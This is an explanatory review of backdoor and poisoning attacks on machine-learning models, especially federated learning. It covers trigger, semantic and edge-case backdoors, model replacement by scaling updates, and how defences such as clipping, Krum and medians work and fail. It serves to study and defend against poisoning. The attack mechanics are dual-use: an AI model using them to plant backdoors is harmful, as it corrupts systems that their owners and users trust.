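# Semantic, random-label and low-probability backdoors in machine learning

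## Poisoned training, backdoors and federated learning

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model gives the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and works as its owners expect on all others. For example, an image classifier might label photographs correctly except for cars with a racing stripe, which it labels as birds. Researchers first showed such attacks on neural networks in 2017. From 2018 they extended the attacks to federated learning, in which a server builds a shared model from the contributions of many phones or organisations without inspecting their data. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) argued that an attacker gains by choosing rare inputs, which ordinary training and test data hardly ever contain. They called the result an edge-case backdoor and reported that it got past several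 defences then in use.

### Training and poisoning

A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list. To classify a handwritten digit, a neural network computes ten probabilities from the pixels, one for each digit, and picks the digit with the highest. The network computes these through a long series of calculations, which can have millions of coefficients, called weights. To set the weights, the trainer gathers labelled examples and chooses a loss function, which measures how far the model's output on an example is from the label. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the total loss. The trainer then tests the model on labelled examples that were not used in training.

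The training algorithm does not distinguish true labels from false ones. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) write the loss over a corrupted training set as the sum of the loss on the honest examples and the loss on the attacker's, and the algorithm lowers this sum. If the attacker's examples share something that the honest ones lack, a large network can fit both sets with little conflict.

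In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples or their labels, and the model is then trained as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's weights directly or, when several parties train a model together, submits a corrupted update. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that data poisoning applies to every kind of learning. Model poisoning is mostly a danger in federated learning and in supply chains, where a supplier can corrupt a model before delivering it.

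Attackers also have different goals. Some want the model to perform badly in general, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls indiscriminate poisoning. The victim can usually notice this because ordinary accuracy falls. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify a list of particular inputs without changing its behavior on others. A backdoor usually covers more than a fixed list, since it has to work on any input with a chosen property, including inputs the attacker has not yet seen. For both targeted attacks and backdoors, the inputs the attacker wants misclassified make up the target set.

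Researchers do not agree on what counts as a "backdoor". Cinà and colleagues and NIST both reserve the word for attacks in which someone adds a pattern, the trigger, to the input at test time, so NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks that need control of both training and test data. Work on federated learning uses the word more broadly. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues introduced what they call semantic backdoors, which act on unmodified inputs, such as every photograph of a green car. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also includes backdoors set off by a label or a feature, as well as those set off by a change to the image. Only the broader definition includes rare inputs, such as a photograph of an unusual aeroplane, because nobody has added a pattern to them.

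### The patch attacks of 2017

The early demonstrations used added patterns. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their honest network classified 99.5% of the digits correctly. They copied some training images, lit a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and retrained. They repeated this for all 90 possible pairs of true and false labels. The backdoored networks' error rate on unmarked images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and they gave marked images the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

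The same group then backdoored a traffic-sign detector, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average clean accuracy fell to 87.1%, but accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell much more, from 88.3% to 76.3%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled the sign in their photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

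In those experiments the attacker ran the whole training process, as a dishonest cloud provider might. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, an insider who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add some images. Their face-recognition data held around 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. After they added 57 pictures of faces with a certain pair of sunglasses, all labelled as one chosen person, the model identified more than 90% of the test faces wearing those sunglasses as that person.

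The average person in the data had fewer than 500 pictures, so the 57 poisoned ones would make up a tenth or more of an average person's set. Papers often cite the result as 57 in 600,000, which makes the amount of poisoning seem tiny. Guo and colleagues define a separate ratio for the poisoned share within one class, which is probably more informative here.

### Two measures of success

Each of these experiments reports clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly, and attack success rate, the share of target inputs that it labels as the attacker wishes. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define attack success rate as the probability that an input bearing the trigger receives the attacker's label. For attacks without a trigger, the rate is calculated over the target set. Neither figure means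 much alone. For example, a model that labels every input "bird" is useless as a classifier, but it has an attack success rate of 100% for any attack whose goal is "bird".

A backdoored model can score near the top on both measures because they use different test sets. The corner pixel that triggered the MNIST backdoor is dark in every ordinary image, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. Semantic backdoors are a little easier to detect because their target inputs can appear in the test data by chance, but these inputs may be too rare to affect accuracy noticeably. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found 21 cars with racing stripes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. If a test set had the same proportion of these cars, a model that misclassified all of them would lose about 0.04 percentage points of clean accuracy, which is less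 than the usual difference between two training runs without an attack. A backdoor with a larger target set is easier to notice. For example, one that made a model classify every 7 as a 1 would cause errors on about a tenth of a digit test, which anyone checking the accuracy would see.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone changes slightly at test time so that an already trained model misclassifies it. In images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. The attacker searches for a weakness already in the model, which can exist even if nobody tampered with the training, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that adversarial examples exploit the existing boundaries a classifier draws between classes, while a backdoor moves those boundaries.

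Semantic backdoors also differ from adversarial examples in practice. An attacker using adversarial examples to make cars mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign would have to alter hundreds of billboards, because the images come from the cars' own cameras. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that an attacker using a semantic backdoor interferes only once, during training, and every car that runs the model then makes the mistake.

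They also hold that pixel-pattern backdoors are strictly weaker than adversarial examples, because the attacker has to both corrupt the training and alter the input, when altering the input would have been enough. This seems right about what is possible, but it leaves out the effort each attack takes. Chen and colleagues observe that earlier adversarial attacks on face recognition needed glasses specially made for each wearer, whereas their backdoor worked with an ordinary pair that anyone could put on.

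The two phenomena may still be related. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model vulnerable to adversarial examples is also vulnerable to backdoors.

### Federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for data that people would rather not upload, such as what they type on their phones. The data stay on the device, which sends out only changes to the model. One round of their method, federated averaging, works as follows.

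1. The server picks a random group of clients (the participating devices) and sends each of them the current model.
2. Each client trains that model for a while on its own data.
3. Each client sends back its new weights, or the difference between the new weights and the old.
4. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the old model. The next round starts from the result.

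In symbols, with *w* for the current model, *wᵢ* for client *i*'s version after local training, *nᵢ* for the number of examples that client holds and *n* for the total across the clients in the round:

w(new) = w + Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) × (wᵢ − w)

Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, so each counts for one tenth of the average, and one weight in the shared model is 2.0. A malicious client trains on poisoned data and raises its copy of the weight to 3.0, a change of +1.0. If the other nine clients leave the weight unchanged, the new shared value is 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.1, a tenth of the way to the attacker's value. If each of the nine instead lowers the weight by 0.1, the changes sum to 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the new value is 2.01. Averaging has then cancelled nearly all of the attack. In later rounds, the server may not select the attacker, and honest training can gradually remove what is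 left.

That is data poisoning, in which the malicious client follows the rules and only its examples are false. A client that poisons the model can instead multiply its change by ten before sending it. If the other nine clients send changes of zero, the new value is 2.0 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.0, the attacker's target. If the nine pull the value down, it is 2.91. Plain averaging sets no limit on how far one client can move the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this attack "model replacement". It works best late in training, when honest clients have little left to change and their contributions roughly cancel out.

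Their experiments support the arithmetic. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them chosen at random in each round. A single malicious client in a single round raised the attack success rate to almost 100%, after which it gradually declined. Accuracy on the main task did not fall. Data poisoning alone, under the same conditions, failed to plant the backdoor. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, model poisoning with 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. However, the test of the backdoor was narrow. They measured the success rate for each feature on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs, and in the main set-up no honest client had any pictures with that feature.

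*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result for a single picture. One malicious client out of ten, scaling up its change tenfold, made the shared model label a chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker. After three rounds the model gave this wrong label with high confidence while still classifying other clothing with good accuracy. Ordinary data poisoning again did not work. A server that inspected each contribution could have caught the scaled-up change, because adding it alone to the model produced much lower accuracy than the shared model had, and its statistics differed from those of honest clients' changes. However, some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the combined result.

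*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) says that data poisoning may be strictly weaker than tampering with model updates, but easier to carry out, because the attacker only has to influence the data a client collects, not break into the training software. It adds that nobody fully understood how much the two differ in what they can achieve. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks, divides attacks the same way and treats tampering with updates as either an alternative or an addition to data poisoning.

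### Why rare inputs might be different

In the worked round, data poisoning failed because the updates from nine honest clients counteracted it. Honest updates do this only if the clients' own data include examples that the backdoor gets wrong. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noticed signs of this in 2018. A backdoor for cars in front of a striped wall persisted better than one for green cars, and they guessed that green cars were closer to the honest clients' data, so honest training overwrote that backdoor sooner. In a model that predicts the next word, backdoors tied to common phrases such as "like driving" also tended to fade faster. These explanations were guesses made after the fact, based on a handful of backdoors that differed in more than rarity.

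Wang and colleagues based their strategy on this guess. They reported that even simple data poisoning can succeed in federated learning if the target inputs are rare enough, and that their attacks needed only 0.5% to 1% of clients to be malicious. They also conceded that targeting rare inputs limits the attack, because the backdoor is seldom triggered and affects few people, though those people may well belong to a group already underrepresented in the data.

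Aiming a backdoor at rare inputs could make it harder to stop in at least two ways. Honest clients may lack the examples that would undo the damage, or the poisoned update may look so much like an honest one from a client with unusual data that a defence cannot reject one without rejecting the other. These explanations call for different remedies. A high attack success rate alone is not enough to tell which applies, or whether rarity helps the attacker at all, because a badly tuned defence could also produce it.

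## Which inputs the attacker targets: random labels, whole classes, shared features and rare inputs

To find out whether rarity itself helps an attacker, researchers have to compare attacks on rare inputs with attacks on other inputs. Two choices describe each attack. The attacker picks a target set *A* and a label map τ, which assigns to each input *x* in *A* the wrong label τ(*x*) that the model should give it. For a list of *r* inputs, Bhagoji and colleagues write the attacker's aim as making the following sum as large as possible, where *f* is the trained model:

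Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = τ(xᵢ)]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore counts the inputs on which the attack works, and dividing it by *r* gives the attack success rate. Some target sets, such as all the photographs of green cars that anyone might take, cannot be listed in full. In that case, the attacker trains on one sample of the set, and researchers estimate the success rate from another.

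### Five kinds of attack

The main kinds of attack differ in *A*, in τ or in both.

- In a random-label attack, *A* is a finite list of inputs that the attacker draws at random from ordinary data, and τ gives each of them a random wrong label.
- In a class-to-class backdoor, *A* contains every input of one class, and τ sends them all to one other class.
- In a feature-based semantic backdoor, *A* contains every input with some natural property, such as a racing stripe on a car. The label is usually the same for all of them.
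- In a trigger-based backdoor, the attacker adds a pattern to an ordinary input *x*, which turns it into T(*x*). *A* contains every T(*x*), and the label can be a single class or can depend on the true class of *x*.
- In an edge-case backdoor, *A* contains natural inputs that are very unlikely under the data distribution, and τ can be any map.

Edge-case backdoors are defined by how often their inputs occur, so one attack can belong to two kinds. For example, Wang and colleagues trained a model to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. This is a feature-based semantic backdoor because the planes share a colour scheme, and an edge-case backdoor because the training data contain no such planes.

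Published classifications of these backdoors differ. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021), which proposes a defence for federated learning, lists random items with flipped labels, "semantic backdoors" that relabel a whole class, and backdoors from the low-probability part of the distribution. This list has no obvious place for backdoors that target a shared feature, such as racing stripes on cars. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) first separates semantic backdoors from trigger-based ones, then divides backdoors again into base-case attacks, on inputs from the centre of the distribution, and edge-case attacks, on inputs from its tail.

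The base-case and edge-case split is more useful for studying rarity, because in principle two attacks could use the same kind of rule and differ only in how common their inputs are. The image attacks that Zhang and colleagues compare also differ in the source, variety and true class of their images. Their base-case attack gave 512 images from one class the label of another, while their edge-case attacks used the Southwest planes or a set of old handwritten 7s.

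In text, the difference between base-case and edge-case triggers is a matter of degree. Zhang and colleagues call a trigger phrase base-case if its words are fairly common in the training data. They describe "Roads in Athens" as an edge-case phrase, but in their list of experiments they mark the whole next-word task, which includes that phrase, as not edge-case.

The label map also affects how hard an attack is, even with the same target inputs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Attack of the Tails*, measured this in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*. They used a small white square as the trigger on CIFAR-10 photographs and poisoned 0.2% of the training images. The attack succeeded 87.8% of the time when every image with the trigger had to receive the same label, but only 43.8% of the time when each of the ten classes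 had to move to the next class in the list. With 5% of the images poisoned, the gap was much smaller, 97.4% against 86.7%. An experiment that compares a random-label attack with a class-to-class backdoor therefore changes both the inputs and the complexity of the map, and either could explain a difference in success.

### What "semantic backdoor" means

The term "semantic backdoor" causes more confusion than any other in this literature, because authors use it for attacks with very different target sets.

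The semantic backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues act on unmodified inputs. The shared feature can occur naturally, like the colour of a car, or be something that only the attacker supplies, such as a special hat or pair of glasses. The attacker may therefore change the scene in front of the camera but not the image file. The researchers' image experiments use naturally occurring features, so their results concern feature-based semantic backdoors.

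Panda and colleagues use the term for flipping a whole class. In their experiment, the attacker wants the model to classify every handwritten 7, about 3,000 images, as a 1. They attribute this attack to *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), but the attack in that paper is narrower. Its dataset contains digits written by 3,383 people, and in the main experiments the attacker targets only the 7s written by 30 of them, about 300 images. Zhang and colleagues also cite the paper as an example of relabelling a class.

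Sun and colleagues tested something closer to a feature-based semantic backdoor, with certain people's handwriting as the feature. A defence shown to stop this kind of backdoor may not stop a class-to-class backdoor, and vice versa. Sun and colleagues also allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled images from the target set, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues had not done in their main set-up.

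*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) uses "semantic" for a natural-looking attribute that the attacker adds. Its attack, SABLE, instructs an image-editing model to add black sunglasses to a photograph of a face, and the poisoned classifier then gets the person's hair colour wrong. The traffic-sign version adds a small blue cap symbol above a stop sign. The experiments are trigger-based because someone edits the images. A real person wearing black sunglasses might set off the same backdoor, and the attack would then work like a feature-based one. The reported success rates come from edited images, so they do not show how often this would happen.

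The meaning changes again in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025). The paper considers a company that trains models for customers and secretly trains them to assign images of something else to one of their classes. In one example, the model classifies images into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the attacker adds to one class all the images from a group of related classes in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. None of the ten labels is right for these images, so the attacker does not replace a true label with a false one. The attack succeeds if the model consistently gives these images the chosen label, which clean models did only at about the rate of chance.

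Natural but rare inputs are hard to classify under at least one formal definition. Möllering's master's thesis, *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, calls a backdoor semantic if its target set lies within the combined training and test data, and "trojaned" if it lies wholly outside them. Southwest planes are absent from CIFAR-10, so this definition groups them with artificial patches, although nobody has added anything to the photographs. Taken literally, it would do the same with any new photograph of a green car. Whether an input could occur without the attacker is a more useful criterion than whether a dataset contains it.

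### What each attack costs in clean accuracy

The size of the target set limits how well an attack can hide from ordinary testing. Let P(*A*) be the share of ordinary test inputs that belong to *A*. If the attack changes nothing outside *A*, then:

loss of clean accuracy = P(A) × (accuracy on A before the attack − accuracy on A after it)

The loss is at most P(*A*), which it reaches when the model used to get every input in *A* right and now gets every one wrong.

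| Target set | Share of test inputs | Largest loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One of 10 equally common classes | 1/10 | 10 points |
| One of 63 equally common classes | 1/63 | 1.6 points |
| 500 items in a test set of 10,000 | 500/10,000 | 5 points |
| 50 items in a test set of 10,000 | 50/10,000 | 0.5 points |
| About 300 7s by chosen writers, among 341,873 digits | 300/341,873 | 0.09 points |
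| A tail with a total probability of 0.0001 | 1/10,000 | 0.01 points |

The row with 63 classes matters because Panda and colleagues flipped 7s in a dataset that includes letters and, by their count, has 63 classes. Flipping a class there would lower overall accuracy less than in a test with only ten digits, but the change would still be easy to see in the results for 7s alone.

Chance variation hides the smallest losses in accuracy. If a model with 90% accuracy is tested on 10,000 randomly drawn images, its measured accuracy varies from one draw to another with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. A loss of 0.01 points is thirty times smaller. The test set also has a 37% chance of containing no images from a tail with probability 0.0001, since (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 is about 0.37.

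For random labels, Panda and colleagues attack 50 random items in a setting with few devices and 500 in one with many. The loss of 5 points assumes that all 500 are in the defender's test set. If the defender tests on other images, the loss could be close to zero, because the attacker targets only those 500.

Random labels also spread the errors across classes. If the 500 items come equally from ten classes of 1,000 images each, the model loses 5 points of accuracy on each class. Panda and colleagues point out that no single class loses much accuracy in this attack, whereas a class-to-class backdoor by definition makes the model fail on the class it flips. A server that checked each class's accuracy would detect the flipped class at once, even among 63 classes.

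All these calculations assume that the damage stays inside *A*. A model that learns to misread the 7s of 30 people may also misread similar 7s written by others, which would make the loss larger.

### Memorising items and learning a rule

A random-label attack gives the model no general pattern to learn. If the attacker labels one ordinary 3 as an 8 and another as a 5, no property of the digits predicts which false label goes with which image. The network has to memorize each exception separately, while thousands of similar 3s with correct labels train it to answer 3. Large networks can do this, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such networks fitted randomly labelled data perfectly.

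Random labels contain far more information than a class-to-class rule. Each of 500 digits has nine possible wrong labels, so a list of random ones contains 500 × log₂ 9, or about 1,585 bits. A class-to-class rule names one of 90 ordered pairs of digits, which takes log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits. The difference in what the network must learn is larger still, because a random-label attack also requires it to tell the 500 images apart from all their neighbours. For a class-to-class backdoor, it can use its existing ability to recognise a digit such as 7.

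A short rule can be hard to plant in federated learning because honest clients may hold many examples that contradict it, as they do for the rule "7 means 1". Similarly, Sun and colleagues argue that targeting images from more writers makes the backdoor harder to plant, because the model has more to learn and honest clients hold more images that correct it.

The distinction also changes what an attack success rate means. For random labels, researchers score the model on the same items the attacker wanted it to learn, so a high rate shows that the model memorised them. Researchers can't test the model on new inputs because the labels follow no rule, and even a new photograph of the same object would not be on the attacker's list. A semantic rule is more useful to an attacker because it should work on unseen inputs, but researchers have to test this with new examples.

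Some experiments separate their training and test data better than others. Herath and colleagues made their test images from photographs that they had not used to make the training triggers. Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest planes, used 196 to train the attack and kept 49 for testing. They then rotated every photograph by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which gave 196 test images, but from only 49 photographs. In their next-word task, where the attacker wants the model to complete sentences about Athens with unflattering words, they scored the model on the same data that the attacker had used, so it could have succeeded by memorising.

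A model can also learn a wider rule than the attacker intended. Berta and colleagues gave their poisoned models foreign images that were not part of the backdoor. In many cases the models assigned these to the poisoned class too, as if they had learned to put anything unfamiliar there. A backdoor can therefore affect many more inputs than the target set contains, and measuring success only on *A* would miss this.

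### What counts as a rare input

Wang and colleagues define rarity with a threshold. Let P_X be the distribution of ordinary inputs. A set of labelled examples is a *p*-edge-case set if, for some small *p* greater than 0,

P_X(x) ≤ p for every example (x, y) in the set.

The definition places no condition on the labels. Wang and colleagues exclude *p* = 0 because, they argue, inputs from outside the distribution are easier to detect than inputs from its tail. But the definition still allows inputs from outside the distribution, since they have probability 0, which is below any positive *p*. Excluding them would require the condition 0 < P_X(*x*) ≤ *p*.

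A more serious problem is that almost any single image is improbable. If inputs vary continuously, every exact input has probability 0, so every set of examples passes the test, including a set of ordinary 7s. Treating pixels as whole numbers hardly helps. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/*p* inputs can have a probability above *p*. With *p* = 0.0001, at most 10,000 images could count as common, and the rest of the about 10^7398 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10 would be edge cases.

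A definition could instead use probability density, which measures how much probability lies near a point relative to the size of the region around it. Density can distinguish crowded regions from empty ones, but it depends on how the inputs are described. Suppose a number *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If we record *z* = *x*² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√*z*). The point *x* = 0.1 now has a density of 5 and the point *x* = 1 a density of 0.5, although the numbers occur as often as before. A neural network changes the description of an image in a far more complicated way, so an image can be in a sparse region of pixel values and a crowded region of the network's internal values.

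The total probability P(*A*) avoids this difficulty and determines how much the backdoor lowers clean accuracy, but it is also an incomplete definition. A handful of nearly identical, ordinary 7s also has a tiny total probability, but honest clients hold many similar digits that would correct the model. To avoid correction, an attacker needs a set that has a low total probability and is unlike the honest clients' data.

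In practice, Wang and colleagues propose estimating density inside a trained network. They pass ordinary examples through the network and record the values in its last hidden layer, from which the network computes its class scores. To these values they fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clouds, with one cloud for each class:

p̂(h) = Σ_c π_c N(h; μ_c, Σ_c)

Here *h* is the list of hidden values for an image, and cloud *c* has centre μ_c, spread Σ_c and weight π_c. An image whose hidden values lie far from every cloud gets a low density. An attacker can use this density to remove candidate images that are too ordinary.

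Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a classifier trained on MNIST and with ARDIS, a collection of digits that priests wrote in Swedish church records in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The MNIST test images had a much higher estimated log density than the ARDIS images, and they conclude that ARDIS can safely serve as an edge-case set. The comparison shows that the network's hidden values for the ARDIS digits are unusual. However, it ranks images by the density of those values rather than by how often the images occur, and it does not give a value of *p*. Wang and colleagues assembled the target sets for all five of their tasks by hand, so the estimate supports the choice of ARDIS after the fact and does not directly support the choice of planes, costumes, tweets or sentences.

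One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues called the construction "loosely defined". The reviewer asked whether almost any data from outside MNIST, such as CIFAR photographs, would get similar scores, and how the attack differed from the earlier backdoor for cars with racing stripes. A second reviewer asked whether the sets in the experiments had the exponentially small probability required for one of the paper's proofs. Both kept their ratings after Wang and colleagues replied, and the first described theirs as positive.

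The complaint about the definition seems largely right. A comparison with unrelated photographs would have shown whether the estimate distinguishes unusual digits from images that are not digits. The Southwest planes differ in degree from the cars with racing stripes, since CIFAR-10 contains a few striped cars and no Southwest planes. The vague definition does less harm to the experiments, because in the main set-up only the attacker holds examples from the target set, whatever their exact probability.

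Researchers also disagree about whether these inputs are rare members of the distribution or lie outside it. Wang and colleagues describe their examples as in-distribution but absent from the original datasets, while Zhang and colleagues call the same Southwest planes "out of distribution". We can't tell from the training data which description is correct. If such planes made up 0.006% of the photographs that could have entered CIFAR-10, a random sample of 50,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time, so their absence is compatible with any share from zero to roughly 0.006%.

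The density estimate is adapted from a method for detecting inputs from outside the distribution. If ARDIS digits stand out from MNIST as clearly as Wang and colleagues report, whoever runs the finished model could use a similar method to flag them when they arrive. The server in federated learning cannot do this during training because it never sees the clients' images.

Whether an input is rare also depends on whose data one considers. Southwest planes are absent from CIFAR-10 but would be common in photographs taken at many American airports. For federated learning, a more useful measure of rarity may be the share of correctly labelled target examples that honest clients hold. An experimenter can set this share directly without changing the rest of the attack.

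## How the defences work and what each one assumes

A federated server cannot see the clients' data, so it can only measure properties of their updates, such as size or distance from other updates, and treat unusual values as a sign of attack. This assumes that poisoned updates have unusual values and honest ones do not. Both assumptions are less certain for rare inputs, since honest clients can hold them too.

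### The size of an update

An attacker who multiplies an update by ten also makes its norm ten times larger. The norm ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. In norm clipping, the server sets a bound *M* and shrinks any longer update to that length without changing its direction:

Δ′ = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

The server could instead discard updates with a norm above *M*, but Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows *M* would stay just below it, so the two methods would have the same effect. In their digit experiments, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds, so a bound of 3 leaves nearly all honest updates unchanged.

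In the ten-client round described earlier, a malicious client sent a change of +10 and moved a weight from 2.0 to 3.0 in one round. With *M* = 0.5, the server cuts the change to +0.5, and the weight moves only to 2.05. But if the attacker returns every round and the other clients leave the weight alone, the weight still reaches 3.0 after 20 rounds. Clipping slows an attack but still relies on honest clients to undo each small step, which they may not do for rare inputs.

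The right bound also changes during training. Panda and colleagues note that honest updates shrink late in training, when the trainer usually reduces the learning rate. If the bound stays fixed, an attacker can then send an update hundreds of times larger than the honest ones without exceeding it. They therefore reduce the bound along with the learning rate.

### Distance from other updates

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) studied Byzantine attackers, who may send anything. They proved that a single such attacker can defeat plain averaging or any other fixed weighted sum, because an attacker who knows the other updates can choose one that makes the sum equal any desired value.

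A server could instead pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two attackers can defeat this rule together. One sends an extreme update, which drags the average of all the updates far away, and the other sends that average, which by definition has the smallest total squared distance. Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, therefore ignores distant updates. With *n* clients in a round and an assumed number *f* of attackers, the server gives each update *i* a score:

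s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to i

Krum uses only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the *m* updates with the lowest scores, so it discards less of the clients' work.

The proof for Krum requires *n* > 2*f* + 2 and assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, whose average is the true gradient *g* (the slope of the loss for each weight). The typical distance of honest updates from *g*, multiplied by a factor that depends on *n* and *f*, must also be smaller than ‖*g*‖. The factor is about 4.1 for six clients and one attacker, and about 14 for 100 clients and two attackers. Near the end of training, the gradient becomes small but the differences between clients remain, so the guarantee no longer holds. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit this. Model replacement also works best at this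 stage.

### Multi-Krum with six updates

Suppose each update is a single number. Four honest clients send 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, an honest client with rare data sends 2.0, and an attacker sends 1.2. The server assumes one attacker, so it scores each update on its 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours.

| Client | Update | Three smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 |
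| Honest | 1.0 | 0, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Honest | 1.1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Attacker | 1.2 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Honest, rare data | 2.0 | 0.64, 0.81, 1.00 | 2.45 |

If the server keeps five of the six updates, it drops the one from the honest client with rare data and keeps the attacker's. The result is 1.04, while the average of the five honest updates is 1.2. No cut-off on the score would remove the attacker's update and keep the one from the client with rare data.

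A proved guarantee does not prevent this. Blanchard and colleagues analysed a version of Multi-Krum that picks one update, removes it and scores the rest again. They left open the simpler version used here, which scores the updates only once. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, first proved that this simpler version is robust. They measure robustness by dividing the squared error of the result by the variance of the honest updates. For six clients, one attacker and five updates kept, their theorem limits this ratio to about 3.7. In the example the ratio is (1.04 − 1.2)² / 0.164, or about 0.16, so the rule easily meets its guarantee even though it excludes an honest client. One of their proofs uses a similar arrangement, in which Multi-Krum drops distant honest updates and keeps attackers' updates that are slightly nearer the centre.

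The example does not show that an attacker could plant a backdoor this way. An update of 1.2 does no harm here because it equals the honest average. Real updates contain millions of numbers, and a useful backdoor might require a change too large to pass as ordinary. Only experiments can show whether it does, and Wang and colleagues ran some of the first on rare inputs.

### Medians and trimmed means

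Other rules compute a central value that a few extreme updates cannot move far. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two that treat each weight separately. For the coordinate median, the server takes the middle value among the clients' values for each weight. For the trimmed mean, it removes a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

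The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point *z* that minimises the total distance to the updates:

Σₖ αₖ ‖z − wₖ‖

Here *wₖ* is client *k*'s version of the model and *αₖ* is its share of the total weight. Because the median minimises plain distances, updates of equal weight pull on it equally hard, however far away they are. Minimising squared distances would give the ordinary average, on which a distant update has a strong pull. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) bases its method, RFA, on an approximation of this median. Unlike Krum and the trimmed mean, RFA does not need an estimate of how many clients are malicious.

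All these rules reduce the influence of the honest client with rare data in the six-number example:

| Rule | Result | Effect on the rare client (2.0) and the attacker (1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.2 | Both count in full |
| Norm clipping, bound 1.5 | 1.12 | 2.0 shrinks to 1.5; 1.2 is unchanged |
| Krum | 1.0 | Neither counts directly |
| Multi-Krum, five kept | 1.04 | 2.0 drops out; 1.2 stays |
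| Trimmed mean, one removed at each end | 1.075 | 2.0 drops out; 1.2 stays |
| Coordinate median | 1.05 | Each counts only as a value above the middle |

With single numbers, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median. Any value from 1.0 to 1.1 minimises the total distance here.

Yin and colleagues assume that every machine draws its data from the same distribution. Honest machines then agree more closely as each collects more data, which makes an attacker's update harder to disguise. Phones belonging to different people may not converge in this way, because their owners write and photograph different things. Pillutla and colleagues' basic bound does not assume a shared distribution, but it depends on how much honest clients differ. If attackers hold 10% of the total weight, the exact geometric median is at most 2.25 times as far from the honest average as the furthest honest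 update is, so one unusual honest client loosens the bound.

Distance-based and weight-by-weight rules also miss different attacks. A change of 1 in a single weight has norm 1, and so does a change of 0.01 in each of 10,000 weights. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) argues that distance cannot distinguish these changes, so an attacker can hide a large change to one weight within the normal distance between honest updates. In the paper's proposed rule, Bulyan, the server first uses a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select *n* − 2*f* updates. For each weight, it then averages only the *n* − 4*f* selected values closest to the median. Bulyan needs at least 4*f* + 3 clients, so it could not run on the six updates above.

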